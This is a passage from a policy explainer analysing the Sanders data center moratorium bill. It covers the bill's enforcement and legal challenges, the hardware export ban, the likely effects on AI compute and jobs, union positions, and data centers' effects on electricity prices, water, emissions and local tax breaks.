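A data center that has already received a state tax break can't truthfully complete the subsidy certification, which says it hasn't, and the sponsors did not explain what should happen in that case. The department would also have to determine which small sites run AI "at scale" before it could report on them, and the bill provides no money for this work.

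The reports would count the jobs that data centers create but not the jobs that AI eliminates elsewhere. The bill would therefore give Congress no new data on AI job losses, the danger Sanders emphasized most, although one condition for ending the halt is a policy to prevent them.

### How the government could enforce the halt

The bill sets no fine or prison sentence for building an AI data center despite the halt, and it gives neighbors no right to sue the builder. The closest thing to a penalty is the secretary's power over future permits, which may be weaker than it appears.

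Local and state governments issue many of the permits that a data center needs. The anti-commandeering doctrine bars Congress from ordering state officials to withhold them, as Legis1 explains in its summary of a September 2026 Congressional Research Service report. The secretary's power would therefore probably be limited to federal permits. Those can still matter, since some of the energy infrastructure for data centers needs federal approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* covers those approvals.

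The Justice Department could probably ask a court to order a company to stop building, and a company that disobeyed could be held in contempt. Lenders and insurers would also be reluctant to support an illegal project worth billions of dollars. Large companies would probably comply even without a schedule of fines. Enforcement would be harder against smaller builders who could plausibly argue that their sites weren't operating "at scale".

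Companies could also challenge Congress's power to impose the halt, since states and local governments have traditionally regulated data centers. The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, which lower courts have widely held includes the internet. Data centers are essential to the internet, so the government would have a good argument. But no court has directly decided whether Congress's power extends to data centers, according to Legis1. Davidson (2026) likewise reported in *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers. It’s not that simple* that the limits of federal authority over them were untested.

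### Whether companies could claim compensation

The bill would not compensate companies whose projects it stops. They could still bring claims under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Courts sometimes treat a severe restriction on using property as a "taking", even if the owner keeps the land.

A temporary halt on building isn't automatically a taking. Courts look at how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled against landowners who had been unable to build near Lake Tahoe for 32 months, but it added that moratoriums longer than a year might deserve special skepticism.

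Suppose a company has spent $4 billion on a $10 billion data center when the halt begins. It could still sell the land and perhaps use the chips elsewhere, so it wouldn't have lost all $4 billion. If it started before anyone in Congress had proposed a moratorium, it would have a better claim than a company that bought land after March 2026. Its loss would depend on how long the halt lasted, which the court would have no way to know.

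Developers have already brought takings claims against local governments. After Hill County, Texas, adopted a moratorium, the company RCM Hill sued for $100 million. In *Machines Fight Back* (2026), lawyers at K&L Gates wrote that the takings claims might attract the most attention because developers elsewhere could use them to seek compensation for outright bans. But they expected the company's main argument in Texas to be that counties lack the power to impose such a moratorium.

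The case didn't settle either question. The county repealed its moratorium two weeks after adopting it, and the company dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, according to WilmerHale.

The developer ECO TIP West has sued Chatham County, North Carolina, over a planned 750 MW data center. It says it has a right under state law to continue because it spent more than $11 million after the county confirmed that the land's zoning allowed the project. That argument would be much weaker against the Sanders bill, because federal law overrides conflicting state law.

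Several other legal theories that WilmerHale expects developers to use also apply to states but not to Congress, including the constitutional ban on impairing contracts and the rule that states may not obstruct interstate commerce. Developers could still bring takings claims or argue that the law is irrational. A moratorium is easier to challenge if the government singles out data centers without a sound factual basis, according to *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development*, a law firm's guide. The owner of the weather-simulation site could make that argument well, since a law about the dangers of AI would have stopped a project that didn't involve AI. But courts usually defer to Congress on economic regulation, so a definition that is too broad in places may still survive.

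### The ban on exporting AI hardware

A halt in the United States alone would encourage companies to build in Canada or the Persian Gulf instead. To prevent this, the sponsors included an export ban. The secretary of commerce would have to block shipments of computing hardware for AI data centers or other large-scale AI work to any country without laws "comparable" to those that would end the halt. Sanders's office presented the export ban as a way to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or build dangerous AI.

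The bill's definition of hardware covers all semiconductors and the products that contain them, such as computers, networking equipment and data storage, not only the most advanced chips. The ban would depend on the purpose of the shipment, so an ordinary laptop for a school in France would not be affected. The sponsors' summary is again less precise than the bill, describing the hardware as "US-origin advanced AI chips and computing hardware". The ban would also apply to reexports, in which a buyer sends the hardware on to another country, and to transfers within a foreign country.

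The bill does not define "comparable" or set a procedure for judging other countries' laws. A government might require approval of AI products but subsidize data centers, or protect workers but give local communities no veto. The secretary of commerce would have to decide whether such laws were comparable.

Probably no country would qualify at first. The European Union has detailed rules for AI, but they don't require governments to approve every AI product, prevent displacement and share AI companies' wealth with the public. The United States wouldn't have such laws either, since the halt would exist because Congress had not passed them. The ban would take effect on the day of enactment, so it would immediately cut off allies such as Britain and Japan as well as China.

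The bill defines "AI data center" only for its section on construction, but the export section uses the term too, so the 20 MW threshold might not apply abroad. This gap matters less because the export ban also covers training or running AI "at scale" anywhere else, though that phrase is as unclear there as in the construction section.

The export ban would continue even if Congress passed the required laws and allowed construction to resume at home. American suppliers could not sell AI hardware to a data center in another country until that country had comparable laws or Congress changed the act.

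## Whether stopping construction would save jobs

When Sanders introduced the bill in March, he explained the link between data centers and AI more clearly than he had in the Senate. He said he was targeting data centers to slow AI down so that Congress would have time to debate rules for it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*. This would protect jobs only if a halt reduced the supply of computing power, the shortage made AI less capable, scarcer or more expensive, employers replaced fewer workers as a result, and Congress used the extra time.

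### Fewer data centers and less compute

A complete halt would almost certainly reduce compute. The amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States. Companies can't run millions of new chips without buildings, power and cooling, so a US halt would stop most of the world's growth in AI compute.

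A construction ban would have less effect if companies could still replace chips in existing sites, which the bill leaves unclear. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, so new chips can increase capacity by more than they increase calculation speed.

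The supply of chips also limits AI. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, identify high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, as the bottleneck in producing the hardware. Slowing construction slightly might therefore change little, because the chips to fill the extra buildings wouldn't exist yet, but stopping it would make buildings the bottleneck.

### How much compute limits AI use

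AI companies already seem to be short of compute. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, from May 2026, estimates that demand for tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, was growing about 10-fold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. The amounts of supply and demand are much less certain than their growth rates. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a large model, and demand was between 200 million and 4 billion.

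Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports other signs of a compute shortage. Anthropic has cut customers' quotas at busy hours, and software developers have complained of usage limits that seem to result from one. Halting construction would make the shortage worse and raise prices.

But employers could keep using AI to replace many workers during a computing shortage, because an employer who expects to save a salary can outbid a student who wants help with an essay. Epoch AI expects a shortage to push everyday users toward smaller models, while companies keep the largest ones for their most productive uses, such as programming. It cites reports that Apple lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, or about $75,000 over 250 working days.

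Owners could also switch existing machines to more profitable work. Epoch AI points out in a separate analysis that the leading AI labs don't use most of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest runs things like image generators and the systems that recommend videos and products.

### What a fixed stock of machines could do

Even if nobody installed another chip, better software would let existing machines do more. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Across the tests, the cost of a given score fell about 13-fold a year.

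Suppose a data center handles 1 million AI tasks a day, and the tasks don't get harder. If the whole 13-fold fall came from more efficient software, the same machines could handle 13 million a day after one year.

That is an upper bound because prices also fall for reasons that don't help an existing machine. New chips are better and cheaper, but a fixed stock of machines doesn't include them. Competition also reduces AI companies' profits, which lowers prices without freeing any computing time. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after AI first reaches a given score, at 75-fold a year, and that the rate drops to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest the early fall is faster because companies briefly charge a premium for new abilities.

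In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the part that comes from software. They looked at models that anyone can download and run, because competition leaves sellers of those models little room for a markup. Then they divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about 3-fold a year. At that rate, the data center could handle 3 million tasks a day rather than 13 million.

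Combining this with the 3.4-fold yearly growth in capacity gives a rough idea of what a halt would do:

| Tasks a day | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, with software improving 3-fold a year | 1 million | 3 million | 9 million |
| Halt, with the 13-fold upper bound | 1 million | 13 million | 169 million |
| No halt, with software improving 3-fold and capacity growing 3.4-fold | 1 million | 10 million | 104 million |

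With the more realistic 3-fold figure, AI would do nine times as much work after a two-year halt as it does today, but less than a tenth of what it would have done without the halt. It would take a little over two years to reach the level it would otherwise have reached in one, so a two-year halt would delay AI's growth by about a year. Companies might then make up some of that delay by installing chips they had stockpiled.

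A halt would probably delay new abilities more than the spread of existing ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the leading models gets 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models are larger and spend longer reasoning. On the same science exam, scores at a fixed cost improved only about half as fast as scores overall, although rising costs mattered less in mathematics and programming. Training new models and running the experiments that lead to better software also take compute. Under a halt, researchers would have to compete with paying customers for machines, which could reduce the yearly software gain to less than 3-fold.

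### From less AI to fewer lost jobs

Existing machines could do a lot of office work if the models were good enough. Li and Bye estimate that AI hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run enough top-quality agents to match the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. If shipments grow 2.5-fold a year, a little over a third of that hardware will have shipped by the end of 2026, enough to match roughly 50 to 250 million employees. These figures are based on every chip running only agents, around the clock, so the practical numbers are much lower.

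The hours of work AI can do also don't translate directly into jobs lost. Epoch AI reports that in November 2026 it gave its own work tasks to six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for an employee. Most office workers still have their jobs because AI can't do all of their work and employers are slow to reorganize. Server shortages matter much less. A halt in construction would help these workers mainly by delaying the models that could do the rest of their work.

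That delay could be valuable if job losses accelerate. Suppose yearly losses would otherwise double every year and add up to the staff's 97 million after ten years. If a ten-year halt made them double every two years instead, about 7 million jobs would disappear in the first decade. If annual doubling then resumed, the total would reach 97 million between four and five years later than without the halt. This is close to the best case for Sanders's plan, since it assumes that job losses follow the supply of AI and that the halt lasts the whole decade. Even then, the halt would only postpone most of the losses unless Congress passed laws in the meantime.

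A halt would do much less to protect jobs that AI can already do. A company replacing its customer service staff this year can probably finish with the machines and models available now. Trucking companies could also keep adding driverless trucks, which carry their own computers, though developers train the driving software in data centers.

### The halt as leverage

Sanders's supporters can also defend the halt as a source of bargaining power, even if it barely slows AI. It would work like a strike, because companies could not build new data centers until Congress passed worker protections.

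The halt would first have to pass Congress, and a Congress with enough support for Sanders's views to pass it could pass the worker protections directly. The halt would help as leverage only if more lawmakers would vote to stop data centers than would vote to tax automation or expand unemployment insurance.

A halt might draw support from both parties. Morgan Scarboro of the lobbying firm MultiState told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the fight over data centers had produced "extremely strange allies", and Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, has backed limits on data centers. But such a coalition could split over when to end the halt. A conservative lawmaker who opposed a data center because of noise or electricity bills would have little reason to keep construction frozen until workers got a shorter week, and could vote to lift the halt as soon as Congress had dealt with those problems.

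The halt would also hurt some companies more than others. Firms that already own large data centers could charge more while nobody could build competing ones. They would still want to grow, but they could wait longer than a start-up that has to rent its compute, and they have the most money for lobbying.

The proposal may already be useful as a threat. The newspaper called the bill "all but certain to fail", but Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, warned that if the White House couldn't get its own light regulation through Congress, "plan B is Bernie at the moment." Carson runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and has received $20 million from Anthropic. Companies that fear a ban have a reason to accept something milder. Tech leaders made a small concession on electricity in March 2026, when they came to Washington to promise to pay for the power they use. A similar promise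 on jobs would cost them far more, because replacing labor is a large part of what they hope to sell.

### Work moving abroad

If companies couldn't build data centers in Virginia, they could try to build them in Canada, and American workers would face the same AI. The bill's export ban is meant to prevent that, and on paper it mostly would, because probably no country would qualify to receive American AI hardware.

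In practice, some hardware would get through. Trade data suggest that smugglers have moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is a serious breach of existing export controls, but it is less than half of 1% of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026, so smugglers couldn't move the whole industry abroad. A bigger weakness may be that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. American officials would have trouble policing chips shipped directly from Taiwan to a third country.

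The ban also covers hardware, not services, so an American employer could still buy AI that runs on servers already in Ireland or Japan, download a free model, or keep using a model already on its own computers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best downloadable models were only about four months behind the best closed ones.

### The China objection

The Trump administration wants AI companies to expand quickly so that the United States stays ahead of China. The American lead in compute is large. Since 2022, the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, according to Bogaart and colleagues. One of China's largest AI data centers, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

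But if American capacity stayed the same and China's grew 3.4-fold a year, the worldwide pace, China would close the seven-to-one gap in about a year and seven months. It would probably take longer, because the export ban would cut China off from American chips and Stewart notes that China's chip supply is more vulnerable to disruption than America's. Still, the United States could lose its lead during a halt of several years, and nothing in the bill would end the halt if China pulled ahead.

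Sanders answers that nobody should want to win a race to eliminate jobs. That is reasonable on employment, since American workers gain little from losing their jobs to an American model instead of a Chinese one. His answer is weaker on military power and on industries that compete with Chinese exporters. If Chinese manufacturers used AI to cut their costs and American ones couldn't, Chinese competition could eliminate some of the jobs that the halt protected from automation.

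### Scarcer cloud services

Cy McNeill, senior director of federal affairs at the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services" and would harm American competitiveness.

He is probably right about AI services, since prices would rise or companies would limit use. That is also how the halt is supposed to protect workers, so supporters and opponents largely agree on what would happen but disagree on whether it would be good. For ordinary services such as email and company records, the risk depends on how courts read the bill. Companies could still build conventional data centers that don't run AI at scale, but AI customers might outbid other users for space in existing ones. A hospital or small business could then pay more for a service unrelated to job losses.

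### Where unions stand

A moratorium would take work from construction workers immediately to protect other people's jobs later. Unions therefore disagree about it, even though most want stricter AI rules. Bomey (2026) writes in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that unions welcome the construction work but worry that AI will replace other jobs.

The building trades, whose members include electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers, have the most to lose from a halt in construction. At the June convention of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, Chrissy Lynch, who heads its Massachusetts branch, and other leaders demanded action on AI. But they made clear that they did not support the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

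Two months earlier, Sanders had held an event on AI with several union leaders, where he opened by calling for the moratorium. The teachers' union AFT lists its own president, Randi Weingarten, among the speakers, along with these leaders:

- Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO
- Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers
- Becky Pringle of the National Education Association
- Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants
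- Jamie Brown of National Nurses United

Shapero reports in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* that Sanders asked at the event how the country could put millions of people out of work "without planning what's going to happen?" Union leaders can share that worry without wanting to stop construction. Shuler's attendance, for example, didn't commit the AFL-CIO to the bill.

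At least two unions backed the bill itself. National Nurses United's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) argues that automating nursing would make patient care worse and less safe. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) also endorsed the bill, complaining that university administrators sign multimillion-dollar AI contracts without a clear educational purpose. Few nurses or professors work in data center construction, so a halt would do little harm to the two unions' members.

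Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) looks for common ground by arguing that construction unions could use their position to demand job protections and a share of the profits from AI companies. The unions would have this leverage without an act of Congress, since a company in a hurry to build needs electricians now. But those electricians would be risking their own work for the sake of accountants and call center staff. In November the labor organizer Stephen Lerner was still urging unions to join the fight against data centers, in an essay on Portside, *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026).

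### Direct help for workers

Sanders's own staff had proposed more direct remedies in their October report. A halt might delay a layoff, but it gives nothing to someone who has already lost a job. Most of the Senate HELP Committee staff's proposals would help that person in some way:

| Proposal | What it could do for a displaced worker | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 32-hour week with no loss in pay | Create openings, because employers need more people to cover the same hours | Makes each hour of labor 25% more expensive, which encourages automation |
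| Robot tax on large corporations | Pay for benefits for workers harmed by AI | The staff set no rate and did not define what counts as a robot |
| At least 20% of large corporations' stock for workers | Provide a share of the profits from automation | The staff did not say whether workers keep the stock after a layoff |
| At least 45% of board seats for workers | Give workers a say before the company decides on cuts | Shareholders keep the majority |
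| Better unemployment insurance | Replace part of the lost income | Usually excludes people who have never had a job |

How well a shorter work week would protect jobs depends on how much labor AI replaces. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 would keep the same number of people employed with 20% less work. That would more than offset the 9% displacement in Goldman's forecast, if people could move easily between occupations. To offset the staff's estimate of 58%, the week would have to shrink to about 17 hours.

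Companies couldn't avoid the robot tax by running their AI abroad, because it would apply wherever the servers were. The staff present it as an alternative to the tax breaks in President Trump's 2025 budget law, which they say will subsidize automation by $360 billion over ten years. A tax that raised the same amount would bring in $36 billion a year. Divided among 9.7 million newly displaced workers a year, the staff's average, that is about $3,700 each. With Goldman's figure of 15 million over a decade, it is $24,000 each, so the tax could do much more for each displaced worker in a moderate disruption than in the one Sanders fears.

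Board seats and stock would mostly help people at large corporations and might do little for a cook at a small restaurant. But with 45% of the board, workers would need the support of only a few other directors to block a plan.

The staff also wanted companies to give notice of smaller layoffs and to report when automation caused them. Workers would have more time to look for another job, and Congress would get the data on AI job losses that the moratorium bill doesn't provide. Some unions have won protections without new laws. The staff pointed to dockworkers on both coasts, whose contracts limit the use of automation to replace them.

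Unemployment insurance is the most direct help for people who have just lost a job, and Congress could expand it without resolving the debates over compute, China or data centers. But the clearest evidence of harm so far is among young people whom employers never hired. They usually can't claim unemployment insurance, get no layoff notice and own no company stock. The shorter week could help them most, if employers hired people to cover the lost hours instead of using software.

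## Measured effects of data centers on electricity bills, water and local economies

Sanders also worries in the Congressional Record that AI will harm the environment and "jack up the cost of electricity." These effects are easier to measure than job losses, though utilities and data center companies keep some of the most useful figures private.

### How much electricity data centers use

US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, 4.7% of the national total, according to *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), enough for almost 100,000 American homes for a year. The researchers work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the Department of Energy funds. They estimated how many servers are running and how much power each uses, then added the power used by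 cooling and other equipment. The total includes ordinary websites and email as well as AI, but not cryptocurrency mining.

They expect data centers to use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. Among other forecasts, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities largely fund, projects roughly 390 to 800 TWh, and in early 2025 the International Energy Agency projected about 430 TWh. The forecasts depend on how many AI chips companies will buy and how heavily they will use them, which is difficult to predict more than a year or two ahead.

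In Berkeley Lab's central estimate, data centers would cause about a third of the growth in US electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. Utilities would therefore need to expand substantially even if Congress stopped data center construction.

### How a data center affects other customers' bills

A utility may need new power lines, substations and power plants to serve a large data center. If regulators let the utility spread those costs across all its customers, households help pay them. But a data center also buys a lot of electricity, so it can take on part of the cost of the utility's existing equipment.

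Imagine a utility that spends $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, which works out to 10 cents per kWh. A new data center then buys another 2 TWh, and everyone pays the same average price:

| Yearly cost of serving the data center | Utility's total cost | Average price per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1.1 billion | 9.2 cents |
| $200 million | $1.2 billion | 10.0 cents |
| $300 million | $1.3 billion | 10.8 cents |

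Other customers save money if the utility can serve the data center for less than its existing average cost per kWh. That is likely where the utility has spare capacity in its power plants and lines, and less likely where it has to build new ones. Regulators could also make the data center pay the full $300 million in the last row, which would leave other customers no worse off.

Data centers can also raise bills through capacity markets, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available at times of peak demand in a future year. All the plants receive the same price, so a small increase in demand can be expensive for everyone. Suppose a region needs 100,000 MW and the price is $50 per MW per day. Data centers add 3,000 MW, or 3%, and the owner of the last plant needed to cover that demand bids $150. Every plant is then paid $150, and the existing customers' yearly cost rises from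 $1.8 billion to $5.5 billion.

### Capacity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest

Something similar has happened in PJM, the largest US grid operator, which covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, as well as Washington, DC. PJM includes Virginia, the state with the most data centers. State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives the auction prices, with each delivery year running from June to May:

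| Delivery year | Capacity price per MW per day |
|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 |
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44 |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00 |

The last auction, in July 2026, reached the maximum price that federal regulators allow, according to PJM (2026). It still left the region with less capacity than its reliability standard requires.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates that existing and expected data centers accounted for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the cost of the July auction, BTW Media reports. Over the last four auctions, it estimates they accounted for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total.

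The monitor also estimated that data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9%, of the wholesale price of power in the first seven months of 2026, according to Utility Dive (2026). The average American home uses 863 kWh a month, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*. If a utility passed on the whole amount, that home would pay about $9 more a month. The average national bill is $142.

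The real effect could be larger than $10.48, because that figure leaves out any effect of data centers on the price of energy itself and on the cost of transmission lines. It could also be smaller, because some utilities own their plants or have long-term contracts, which protect their customers from auction prices, and because data centers pay part of the capacity cost themselves.

Much of the cost is for data centers that don't exist yet. In the December 2025 auction, the monitor linked $6.5 billion to data centers, including $6.2 billion for unbuilt sites that might open in time, Utility Dive reported. If developers cancel some of them, customers will have paid for capacity they didn't need. A halt would remove many of these projects from future forecasts and could lower prices in later auctions. But PJM has already held its main auctions for the period through May 2029, so households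 would probably wait years for most of the savings.

### Electricity prices across the country

Studies of retail prices show a much weaker effect. EPRI's *Have data centers raised your electric bill?* (2026) compares states' price changes between 2015 and 2024 with data centers' share of each state's electricity use, and finds almost no relationship. Data centers use more than 20% of Virginia's electricity, yet the state's prices rose less than average in recent years. In California, where data centers grew only modestly, average prices rose 40% between 2019 and 2024, mainly because of wildfire costs. EPRI also found that utilities' costs per unit tend to fall as demand grows, as in the first row of the utility example.

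Other researchers have found exceptions. A Georgia Tech working paper reports a small average increase in retail rates in a group of US counties after their first data center arrived, according to *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) by the energy consulting firm E3. E3 thinks a firm estimate will require more research. It also notes that a Berkeley Lab study found that the PJM region was an exception to the national pattern.

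Part of the disagreement comes from timing. EPRI's price data end in 2024, and PJM's first very high capacity price took effect in June 2025. Data centers may well have lowered some customers' bills while the grid had spare capacity, then begun raising them once capacity ran short.

*Data Centers in Virginia*, a 2024 report by the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, found that data centers were paying the full cost of their service at the time. But it projected that by 2040, rapid growth would add $14 to $37 a month, after inflation, to costs for a typical household served by the state's largest utility.

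### Meta's data center in Louisiana

The Meta data center that Sanders compared to 1.2 million homes is called Hyperion and is under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana. According to EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?*, the average home bought 10,791 kWh in 2022, and the average Louisiana home bought 14,774 kWh. The average power use of 1.2 million homes is therefore:

- **US homes:** 1.2 million × 10,791 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours = about 1,480 MW
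- **Louisiana homes:** 1.2 million × 14,774 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours = about 2,020 MW

The U.S. Senate bill's finding that Hyperion will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans fits the higher figure. The city uses just under 6 TWh a year, and three times that is an average of about 2,000 MW.

Both comparisons are reasonable for the early plan, which included three gas plants with about 2,300 MW of capacity, but they are too low for the finished site. Mark Zuckerberg had already said that Hyperion could grow to 5,000 MW over several years, as quoted in ITPro's *Meta working on a 5GW data center to supercharge AI infrastructure*. If it used that much power continuously, it would consume as much electricity as about 4 million average American homes.

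Two days after Sanders introduced the bill, Meta and the utility Entergy announced seven more gas plants for Meta's Hyperion AI campus, bringing the total to ten. *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* (Blum, 2026) reports that the ten plants would have 7,500 MW of capacity and increase Louisiana's generating capacity by more than 30%. A utility's capacity exceeds the power it supplies because it needs spare plants for repairs and breakdowns.

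Sanders and the bill both wrongly describe the site as "the size of Manhattan." Zuckerberg said it would cover "a significant part of the footprint of Manhattan." Donald Trump made the same exaggeration as Sanders in January, when describing a map Zuckerberg had shown him (Fortune, 2026). Manhattan covers about 14,500 acres. Meta started with 2,250 acres and later bought another 1,400, so the whole property is about a quarter of Manhattan's size. Meta originally planned a little over 4 million square feet of buildings, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Entergy Louisiana to Power Meta's Data Center in Richland Parish*. That is about 92 acres of floor space, equal to less than 1% of Manhattan's area.

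Entergy says Meta will pay for the plants, so other customers won't have to. Meta has also agreed to pay for 240 miles of transmission lines, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Critics worry about what happens when the contract ends after 15 years, because gas plants usually run for 30 years or more. If Entergy spread the cost of a plant evenly over 30 years, half would still be unpaid when Meta could leave. The Alliance for Affordable Energy similarly warns in *As Larger AI Data Centers Race into Louisiana* (2026) that ratepayers could be left with half the cost. They would lose much less if another large customer wanted the power.

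In March Blum estimated that all ten plants would cost nearly $11 billion, but S&P Global later estimated $12.9 billion for the seven new ones alone. One plant already under construction is over its original budget, Hawkins (2026) reported in November in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar*. State regulators plan to vote on the seven new plants on 16 December. In *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*, Hawkins (2026) reports that Louisiana groups have asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the regulators adopted their fast-track process without telling the public.

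### Water on site and at power plants

Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water. They also use water indirectly, because many of the power plants that supply them need it for cooling. Berkeley Lab's 2024 report estimated that US data centers consumed 66 billion liters (about 17 billion gallons) on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed about 800 billion liters, 12 times as much.

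US farms consumed about 73 billion gallons of water a day for irrigation in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey. At that rate, irrigation uses as much water in six hours as data centers used on site in a year, and as much in three days as power plants used in a year to generate the data centers' electricity.

Data centers' water use looks much larger when compared with household needs. A United Nations University report projects that by 2030 the worldwide water footprint of AI data centers will equal the basic domestic needs of 1.3 billion people, according to Tech Newsday's *AI data centers could consume nearly 1,000 TWh of electricity by 2030* (2026). Both comparisons can be correct because people need far less water for drinking and washing than farms need to grow food.

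A data center that evaporates water in a dry county can strain the local supply even if the industry's national use is small. JLARC found that most Virginia data centers used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. Cooling systems that evaporate less water often need more electricity, which may increase water use at power plants elsewhere.

### Greenhouse gas emissions

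Once a data center is running, most of its emissions come from generating the electricity it uses. US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024. If that electricity came from the average mix of US power plants, generating it emitted about 70 million metric tons of carbon dioxide, or roughly 1.5% of the country's energy-related emissions.

New data centers could be dirtier than that average. EPRI expects gas to dominate new power generation for AI in the near term, according to E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. The article also cites the research firm Cleanview, which found that a third of planned data centers would have on-site power, most often from gas, though many of the companies have promised to use renewable energy.

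If the ten gas plants for Meta's Hyperion data center ran at 60% of capacity, they would emit about 16 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.3% of US energy-related emissions. Meta has agreed to help fund up to 2,500 MW of renewable energy and batteries, which could offset part of these emissions.

### Local jobs and tax breaks

Data centers employ far more people during construction than afterward. JLARC found that a typical 250,000-square-foot building in Virginia needs about 1,500 workers at the height of construction, which takes 12 to 18 months. About 50 people then work there full time, roughly half of them contractors. An area can keep construction workers busy for years by approving one building after another, as northern Virginia has, but those jobs last only while new data centers are being built.

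Louisiana officials announced that Meta's Hyperion data center would bring about 5,000 construction workers at the peak and at least 500 permanent jobs. On the original $10 billion plan, that is one permanent job for every $20 million. These were forecasts, and outsiders have trouble checking them. In August 2026 the state's utility regulators rejected an independent judge's recommendation and voted 3–1 against allowing subpoenas for information on Meta's jobs and power demand (McEwen, 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*).

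States often attract data centers by exempting their equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption cost $928 million in fiscal year 2023, by JLARC's count. Louisiana offers an exemption to data centers that invest at least $200 million and create 50 jobs. At the state's 5% sales tax rate, every $1 billion of exempt equipment saves a company $50 million, or $100,000 for each of Hyperion's 500 promised jobs. Servers wear out or become outdated within several years, so a company can claim the exemption again when it replaces them.

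The tax break costs the state nothing if the company would otherwise have built elsewhere, and 500 jobs matter in rural Richland Parish. But states compete for the same projects, so some of the tax breaks probably go to companies that would have built in the United States anyway.

### What pricing and siting rules could fix

Regulators can deal with most effects on bills by charging data centers for the costs they cause. PJM's market monitor wants new data centers either to bring their own power generation or to buy it separately through 15-year contracts, which would keep their demand out of the auction that sets everyone else's price. Longer contracts and exit fees would reduce the risk in Louisiana. The promise tech leaders made in March to pay for their own power is weaker because regulators can't enforce it. Meta was one of the seven companies that made it, according to E&E News' *Meta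 plans 7 new gas plants to power massive Louisiana data center*. In June, federal regulators began investigating whether regional grids divide the cost of upgrades fairly, Marshall (2026) reported in *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*.

States can also address water use and tax breaks without a national halt. They can refuse permits where water is scarce or require data centers to use recycled water, and they can repeal their own tax exemptions.

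Power shortages are harder to fix with prices alone. PJM's December 2025 auction fell about 6,520 MW short of its reserve target, compared with a 210 MW shortfall in the previous auction, according to Utility Dive (2026). PJM expects peak summer demand to grow from 156,000 MW in 2026 to 183,000 MW by 2030, and developers may not be able to build enough power plants in time at any price. Grid operators could refuse to connect new data centers until there is enough power, or connect only those that agree to shut down at peak times. This would effectively halt some projects, but only in regions with a shortage.

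Climate change is Sanders's best environmental argument for stopping construction before writing rules. Congress could require data centers to use new clean power, but if passing such a law takes five years, utilities will have built many gas plants that can run for decades. A halt would prevent some of the emissions from those plants. But it would also stop data centers that run on clean power, and those in places with spare capacity, where a large new customer could lower other people's bills.

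## How cities, states, voters and Congress have responded

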